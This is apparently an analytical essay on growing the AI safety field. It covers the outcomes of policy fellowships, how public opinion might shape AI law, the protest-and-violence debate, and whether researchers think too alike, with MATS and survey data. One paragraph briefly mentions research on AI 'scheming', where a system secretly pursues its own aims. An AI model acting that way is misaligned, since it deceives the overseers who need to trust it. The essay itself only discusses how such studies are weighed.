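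Some experienced officials are already interested in AI safety. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, two interviewees with more than 25 years' experience each, one from international policy and one from government, described colleagues who were thinking of moving into the field. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* includes a former senior US Army official who had helped write rules for weapons that use AI. But a commenter with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, said several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. Organisations that share this view will gain little from a campaign that interests experienced officials.

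No policy fellowship seems to have published figures on how its fellows first heard of AI safety, whether through a video, a university or a friend. Programmes do publish where their fellows went afterwards. Talos Network runs a European fellowship with an eight-week reading group, a week in Brussels and, for some fellows, a paid placement. According to Talos Network's *Support Talos AI Policy Placements*, 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, or 70%, moved into jobs that contribute directly to AI policy and safety. If its planned 2026 budget of €2.5 million paid only for its usual 50 fellows, and 70% of them took such jobs, the cost for each fellow who did so would be about €71,000. The true figure is probably lower, because the budget also pays for a new programme for people with at least ten years' experience.

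Talos published these numbers to raise money, and a reader asked whether its fellows reduce AI risk more than the people the same employers would otherwise have hired. The answer depends on who pays the fellow's salary. When an office hires a fellow for an existing vacancy, the fellowship's effect is the difference between the fellow and the next candidate, which may be small. But the fellowship pays the salary for placements, so the office may gain someone it could not otherwise have afforded.

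Outside-funded salaries have also drawn the strongest criticism. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes Horizon's placements in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, and quotes a critic who accuses the AI industry of putting staff in Congress to write its own rules. Horizon replied that its programme does not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology. If so, its placements are less of a conflict of interest than the critic thinks, but also weaker evidence that such placements help AI safety, because some fellows may not share the field's concerns.

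### How public opinion might change the law

Campaigners hope that hearing about the dangers of AI will make people care, and lead some to write to a representative or change their vote. Politicians would then have a reason to pass rules even if companies lobby against them. Customers may also have influence. John Sherman of GuardRail Now wants to "make unsafe AI bad for business".

Political scientists disagree about how much public opinion affects policy. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that economic elites have far more influence over American policy than average citizens do. Paul Burstein found that public opinion affects policy, and more so when people consider the issue important.

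Recent polls show that many people are uneasy about AI, but they measure different things. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's latest survey of the British public, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023, as Transformer reported. Someone could say this without wanting any particular law. In an NBC News poll that Transformer described in spring 2026, American voters had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. That poll measured general dislike, which could come from fear of losing a job, irritation with chatbots or worry about human extinction. Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men.

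Felix de Simone, an organiser at the campaign group PauseAI US, says that pausing the development of AI that matches people at most work is broadly popular. Pollsters could test how firm that support is by including a drawback in the question, for example by asking whether the government should stop such work even if China continued. Support would probably fall, but the lower figure would be more useful to a legislator.

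Even firm public support may count for little if few people base their vote on the issue. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 70% favour a law on AI testing and 15% oppose it. If 2% of the supporters and 12% of the opponents would change their vote over it, a candidate who backs the law gains 1,400 votes and loses 1,800. If a campaign raised the supporters' share from 2% to 3%, the candidate would gain 2,100 votes and come out ahead, even though nobody's opinion of the law had changed. A survey that asked only about opinions would show no effect from the campaign.

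The numbers campaigns have reached so far are small by this standard. The Siliconversations video prompted about 2,000 emails, which would be fewer than five per office if spread evenly over the 435 districts of the US House of Representatives.

### Should there be a mass movement?

Alex McCoy, who builds coalitions on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks AI safety needs a movement because Congress will legislate on AI whatever experts do. He told Transformer that organised groups will decide what the law contains, and that people worried about catastrophe will be left out if they stay out of the process. They can't outspend the industry. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million. McCoy thinks only an alliance with groups that already have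 members and votes can match that.

McCoy would lead with jobs, children, surveillance and data centres, which he calls symptoms. He thinks the underlying problem is that a few investors and executives hold enormous power and answer to nobody, and that this is also why a dangerous system might be released. His argument is partly about legitimacy, since he thinks rules that affect everyone's work should not depend on private conversations between experts and officials.

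Whether such a coalition would drop extinction risk, as Leicht fears, depends partly on the laws it demands. A rule that companies must let outsiders test a system before release could protect children from harmful chatbots and also reveal that a system deceives its users, whereas a limit on data centres' water use would do nothing about deception. Transformer answers Leicht by arguing that extinction risk ranks so low with the public that a coalition may be the only way to get it into law. That is a reason to join a coalition, but not a reason to expect its other members to keep extinction risk among their demands when they negotiate.

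Supporters and opponents of public outreach both fear that AI safety will become the cause of one political party. De Simone, who used to work in environmental policy, says that climate change became polarised in the United States and that AI campaigners must avoid this "at all costs". After Senator Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares in Berkeley in February 2026, a Republican might already reasonably see the issue as belonging to the left. Fellowships such as Horizon's could suffer, because they need offices in both parties to accept their fellows. But staying quiet does not guarantee support from both parties either, as Trump's revocation of Biden's order on AI showed.

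Leicht also worries that protesters will discredit more moderate organisations. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist reportedly made a threat. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. He had reportedly written online about extinction from AI and posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

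One campaigner lost his job over careless language. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the companies down.

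Transformer argues that decades of climate campaigning have led to few attacks on oil executives, and that a movement may give angry people something better to do. The comparison is reassuring but limited, because climate campaigners rarely claim that one company might kill everyone within a few years. But the arrested man could have read warnings of extinction without any mass campaign, since writers had been posting them online for years. Two people arrested over a separate shooting at Altman's house reportedly had no connection with the first man.

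Confrontational protest can also help moderates. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that it can raise everyone's profile or, especially if it turns violent, damage a whole movement. Her example is Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the tactic, but Social Change Lab credits the protests with making insulation a much bigger issue, which moderate groups then used to win policy changes. Energy prices in Britain were also rising sharply at the time, so insulation might have attracted attention anyway.

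Most of this dispute concerns a movement that doesn't yet exist. The San Francisco protest where Soares spoke drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said that people who understand AI safety tend not to like protesting. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which quickly won over the public. But the campaigners formed their committee in 1787, Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and full abolition took about three more decades. That is too slow for someone who expects dangerous AI within five years.

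### From a larger audience to a result

The evidence for each of these benefits is incomplete. For operations staff, Marais's story and the interviews show that public material draws people to the field, but employers have not yet shown that they will hire many of them. For policy staff, Talos can name 58 people in relevant jobs, but supporters of broad outreach can only assume that outreach brought some of them in. Public campaigns have changed what people say in surveys, at least for a while, but the claim that those opinions will lead to laws on catastrophic risk is still a forecast.

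Campaigners could test part of that forecast before a law passes. They could run the same local campaign in a randomly chosen half of the 435 House districts and none in the rest. A few months later, they would compare how many members from each group had co-sponsored a bill on AI testing. With about 200 districts in each group, the comparison would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of co-sponsors from 10% to 20%. They could also compare the number of calls to each office and record whether members from one party had started to avoid the subject.

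## Whether wider recruitment makes the field think less alike

Supporters of broad outreach also claim that it would improve how AI safety researchers think. A field is a monoculture when most people in it share the same background, assumptions and methods, and so make the same mistakes. If AI safety is a monoculture, a thousand careful people could overlook the same danger, and recruiting another thousand like them would not help. Critics of recruiting at elite universities have a similar worry, but people from many universities can also think alike if they have read the same books and depend on the same funder.

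*Intellectual diversity in AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, blames the field's shared reading for its like-mindedness. It complains that insiders don't think newcomers are worth talking to until they accept the basic premises, roughly "all of Superintelligence and some of Yudkowsky". As an example of a mistake that survived this way, it cites Ben Garfinkel's argument that the classic case for a sudden catastrophe confused two jumps, one from today's systems to human-level AI and one from there to superintelligence. In his view, people argued for the second while taking the first for granted, and so overestimated the chance of a catastrophic leap.

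Transformer describes a 2025 warning from researchers who compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. Most of the scheming papers come from overlapping groups of authors in a close community that already expects AI to be dangerous, so they may read too much into what a model does. They could still be right, but several papers from this community are weaker evidence than the same number from independent researchers.

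Researchers can also make the same mistakes because they defer to the same people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute pioneered agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason. One researcher the institute had supported recalls that when it more or less declared defeat, many people decided that any similar approach was hopeless.

### What shared errors cost

Suppose n researchers estimate the same quantity, such as the chance that a safety method will fail, and are equally accurate on average. Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors. At ρ = 0 one person's error tells you nothing about another's, and at ρ = 1 everyone makes the same error. Averaging their estimates is then only as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

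effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance, or average squared error. If each estimate has variance σ², the average of n independent estimates has variance σ²/n. A correlation of ρ between estimates multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which is the same as dividing n by that factor.

With ρ = 0.2, a hundred researchers count as about 4.8 independent ones. Doubling the group to two hundred raises that to 4.9, and adding more similar recruits can never raise it above 1/ρ, or 5. The table shows how much this figure depends on who joins. In every row, the newcomers' errors correlate with one another at 0.2 and everyone's estimate counts equally.

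| Who joins the first 100 researchers | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.8 |
| 100 people whose errors correlate with the first group's at 0.2 | 4.9 |
| 100 people whose errors correlate with the first group's at 0.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 people whose errors are independent of the first group's | 9.6 |
| 10 people whose errors are independent of the first group's | 5.7 |
| 100 independent people whose typical error is twice as large | 3.8 |

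Ten outsiders therefore add more than a hundred insiders do. If the field gave those ten about 43% of the weight, the effective number would rise from 5.7 to 8.4, but in practice ten newcomers rarely get that much attention. The last row shows that independent people who know much less can make the average worse.

Nobody has measured ρ for AI safety, and research is closer to a search than to an average of guesses. One person with a working experiment can be right when everyone else is wrong, and colleagues can check the result, so the field needs only one approach to work. If ten teams each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If all ten rely on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance is 10%. Variety therefore looks even more valuable in a search than in an average, provided that the teams with unusual ideas are as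 good as the others.

### How alike AI safety researchers are

People point to what researchers have in common rather than to a measured correlation. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers about 125 alignment researchers who responded in 2024. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, and most respondents were under 30. About 55% described themselves as progressive, and four people described themselves as conservative.

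AE Studio recruited its survey respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so it mostly reached people who read the same two websites. This sampling probably makes the field look more uniform than it is. Someone who abandoned the survey halfway suspected that it had attracted junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year.

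Data on fellowship applicants are more recent. These are the shares of women among people who gave their gender in MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*:

| Cohort | Women among applicants | Women among those who passed the mentors' bar |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 24% | 30% |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 27% | 21% |
| 9 (winter 2025–26) | 29% | 31% |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 31% | 28% |

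These figures cover only 54–62% of applicants in each cohort, so the true shares could differ. Across the four cohorts, 7.8% of women and 8.2% of men passed, so selection seems to have done little to change the gender balance. But the applicant pool did change. By MATS's own count, 4.6 men applied for every woman in winter 2023–24, compared with 2.1 in summer 2026. Mentors, who choose the fellows, were much more heavily male, with 12 men for every woman in winter 2023–24.

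Ethnicity is harder to judge, since MATS warns that most groups are small and that many applicants in cohort 9 left the question blank. In its call for summer 2026 applications, MATS says about half of its fellows come from outside the United States.

A more even gender balance might change which problems people choose. Among 719 MATS applicants in 2024, men were more likely to be interested in mechanistic interpretability (working out the computations inside a model), and women were more likely to be interested in AI governance and in how AI systems might cooperate. MATS suggests that this reflects what people had studied, since men dominate software engineering and physics while women are well represented in the humanities. If so, a programme that wanted different ideas would do better to recruit by discipline than by gender. AE Studio reports that women and men differed on basic questions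 about alignment, but its sample had nine men for every woman and included only about a dozen women.

More than 55% of respondents to AE Studio's survey wanted alignment to draw on more disciplines. Some named cognitive psychology, neuroscience, game theory, law, sociology and philosophy, though hardly anyone proposed a way to bring in people from those fields. AI safety researchers don't collaborate much even with researchers in AI ethics, a closely related field that studies harms such as discrimination. In one analysis of co-authorship, over 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between them.

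AE Studio's respondents were most enthusiastic about testing models for dangerous abilities and interpretability, and least enthusiastic about theory. Yet they generally doubted that existing research covered the plausible approaches or was on course to solve alignment. So people can see that their field is narrow and still make the same choices as everyone else. AE Studio has a stake in this finding because it works on neglected approaches.

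Researchers disagree more about the future. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by FAR.AI, reports on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven thought the first human-level AI would resemble today's language models, and four thought it would be quite different. Seven broadly accepted the standard story in which a misaligned system takes control, and two explicitly rejected it. The interviewer had expected less dissent, but had chosen people partly for their diversity of opinion and could not get an interview with anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The wide range of estimates in the February 2026 summit poll also suggests that insiders disagree about the danger.

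Members may even overestimate how much the field agrees. Most of AE Studio's respondents did not expect human-level AI within five years, but they predicted that their colleagues did. They also wrongly predicted that colleagues would see safety research and more powerful AI as incompatible aims. A newcomer who hears of a supposed consensus may adopt a view that most insiders don't hold.

### The same reading and the same gate

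Broad outreach makes the field's thinking more varied only if the people it brings in keep thinking differently from existing members. Marais, the web designer, went from a YouTube video to an introductory course on effective altruism. Viewers who follow such a path meet much the same arguments as students in a campus reading group. That could raise the newcomers' correlation with the first group from zero to 0.1, which cuts the effective number in the table above from 9.6 to 6.5. The message can also narrow the intake from the start, if doom framing mainly attracts people who already share a particular fear.

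Applicants recruited more widely still face the same selectors. For summer 2026, according to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the fellowship asked applicants to rank the risks from AI and gave them up to 100 points for how closely their order matched a reference order. The aim was to find people working on AI safety for the right reasons. That is sensible for a programme with few places, and a very low score may only mean that someone has not thought about the subject. But someone who has thought hard and reached an unusual conclusion also loses points. MATS calls the score a cheap and effective screen, but it judged this by how well the score predicted whom mentors would choose, and mentors may favour people who agree with them.

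MATS gives less weight to research experience in distant fields, which also counts against people from other disciplines. But mentors in different areas look for different skills. In MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, an applicant one standard deviation better at mathematics had about 3.2 times the odds of being on an interpretability mentor's list. The odds rose by only about 16% for mentors who study how to control AI systems, and barely changed for those who test them for dangerous abilities. These estimates are rough because they come from a few dozen successful applicants in each area.

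The pressure to conform may continue after admission. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), the researcher John Wentworth argued that the field mostly works on easy problems, like a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. He imagined two newcomers. Alice takes on a hard problem, realises after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob takes on an easier problem and produces small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks newcomers also turn away from hard problems of their own accord and rationalise this afterwards.

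If he is right, a larger intake changes little. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems, and each year 60% of those on hard problems give up, compared with 20% of those on easy ones. After three years, about 3 people are working on hard problems and 26 on easy ones. With 200 newcomers, the numbers would be 6 and 51, and hard problems would still have only 11% of the researchers.

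Critics doubt that researchers are wrong to work on easy problems. One reviewer said that much of what Wentworth describes is correct prioritisation and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. Another reviewer, however, reread the essay a year later and found it insightful about recruitment and the habit of avoiding difficulty. The researcher Leo Gao compared the dispute with the history of AI, in which steps that looked easy led to progress. Many academics dismissed neural networks as a distraction from the real nature of language, and few admired GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, when it appeared. Wentworth then conceded that interpretability could plausibly solve the central problems if the field had about ten times as long as he expects.

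### Variety by design

Organisers who choose people individually can also choose people who differ from one another. MATS did this when it selected mentors for winter 2024–25. Twelve advisers rated the 87 applicants out of ten. MATS generally accepted everyone who scored 7 or more, and took some who scored between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. It had already decided that interpretability dominated an earlier cohort too much.

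| Research area | Mentors who applied | Mentors accepted | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 28% | 18% | 23% |
| Oversight and control | 21% | 29% | 31% |
| Evaluations (testing models) | 16% | 21% | 22% |
| Governance | 17% | 16% | 10% |
| Agency (including agent foundations) | 17% | 16% | 13% |

MATS accepted 7 of 24 interpretability applicants, compared with 11 of 18 in oversight and control. If it had accepted both groups at the same rate, interpretability would have kept its lead. But the two smallest areas had even smaller shares of the fellows than of the mentors, so the selection corrected one imbalance more than it spread fellows evenly across areas. The advisers came from AI safety non-profits, company safety teams, policy institutes and grantmakers, but half of them worked on control, so their errors may overlap too. If those errors correlate at 0.5, the median applicant's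 four ratings are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones.

MATS tried to widen its panel of advisers for summer 2025 by adding Garfinkel, who had criticised the classic arguments, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, a conference for more theoretical work. One critic still thought outsiders could not judge the process from statistics about unnamed advisers, and MATS then published most of the names.

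Wentworth would go further and recruit people with the skills of a postdoctoral physicist. He says that physicists at the ILIAD conference saw ways into problems that other newcomers find impenetrable, because they could borrow mathematical tools from elsewhere. This would be targeted recruitment of a group that student clubs mostly miss. He is relying on his own impression of people who had already chosen to attend a conference on the subject. One doctoral student in physics replied that MATS seemed to be the only way in, and that it sounded like a good way to end up working on whatever is easiest to study rather than what matters most.

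Others have sought people from other disciplines. Irving and Askell (2019), then at OpenAI, argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that experiments with human participants could test some alignment methods before AI systems were good enough to take part, and that psychologists knew how to run such experiments. PIBBSS, a fellowship that began in 2022, pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, biology and philosophy with mentors in AI safety. Comparing what PIBBSS and MATS fellows were working on two years later would show whether the PIBBSS fellows had brought questions from their own fields or taken up the usual ones in AI safety.

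### Whether diverse groups beat able ones

People who want a more varied field sometimes cite a mathematical result from *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Lu Hong and Scott Page simulated solvers looking for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a ring. Each solver had three step lengths, for example 3, 7 and 11, and moved whenever one of those steps led to a higher value. When one solver got stuck, the next continued from the same place. Ten solvers drawn at random did better together than the ten best individual solvers, because the best tended to use similar steps and got stuck in the same places.

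Hong and Page also proved a theorem. It assumes that no single solver always finds the best answer, but that for any other answer, some solver can find a better one. Teams are drawn from a pool large enough to contain many copies of every solver. A team of the best individuals then consists of copies of one solver, so it gets stuck wherever that solver would. A large enough random team almost certainly includes every kind of solver, so it almost certainly finds the best answer.

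The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem as stated needed a further assumption and was close to trivial once repaired. Her point is strong because the assumptions already guarantee that the random team can solve the problem. The theorem shows that identical experts add nothing to one another, which the correlation formula also gives at ρ = 1. It does not show that varied researchers outperform able ones in a real field, where the ablest researchers are not identical. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) found that the simulation's result depended on how random the values were, and that teams of the best performers could win when the problem had more structure.

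Read generously, the simulation supports something close to MATS's rule for mentors, which sets a minimum standard and then considers variety among the people who meet it. It doesn't support lowering standards, because everyone on the random team can do the task.

### The case for thinking alike

Homogeneity can also have good causes. Leicht, in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, traces it to a strategy that was sound at first. In 2021 few people took the dangers of advanced AI seriously, and those who did came from the same circles and had very few funders. Shared assumptions also save time. Alex Altair, who recently recruited a small research team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. *We are incredibly homogenous*, a critique of effective altruism, says uniformity is efficient in the short term but predicts worse judgement in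 the long run. People who think they have five years to make advanced AI safe may reasonably choose the short-term efficiency.

Some shared assumptions may also be true. Biology would not benefit from recruiting followers of Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. *Intellectual diversity in AI safety* raises this objection and answers that AI safety has far less tested knowledge to protect. One commenter's experience is a little evidence for the shared assumptions. He began working on AI safety before reading *Superintelligence*, disliked the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's approach, and had a background in numerical algorithms, but he still concluded that the classic arguments needed only modest repairs. His agreement counts for more than that of someone who learned the subject from those arguments, though he is one person and had learned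 a great deal from colleagues by then.

Close cooperation conflicts less with variety of thought if people cooperate within groups and the groups differ from each other. Suppose 100 researchers work in ten groups of ten. Within a group, people share methods so closely that their errors correlate at 0.8, but errors are independent between groups. Each group then counts as about 1.2 independent researchers and the whole field as about 12, compared with 4.8 if all 100 people's errors correlated at 0.2. Wentworth similarly proposes that newly recruited physicists form a community mostly separate from the existing one. Such groups would need their own reading and probably their own funders, which recruiters cannot supply. Groups that apply to the same grantmaker each year have a strong reason to become alike.
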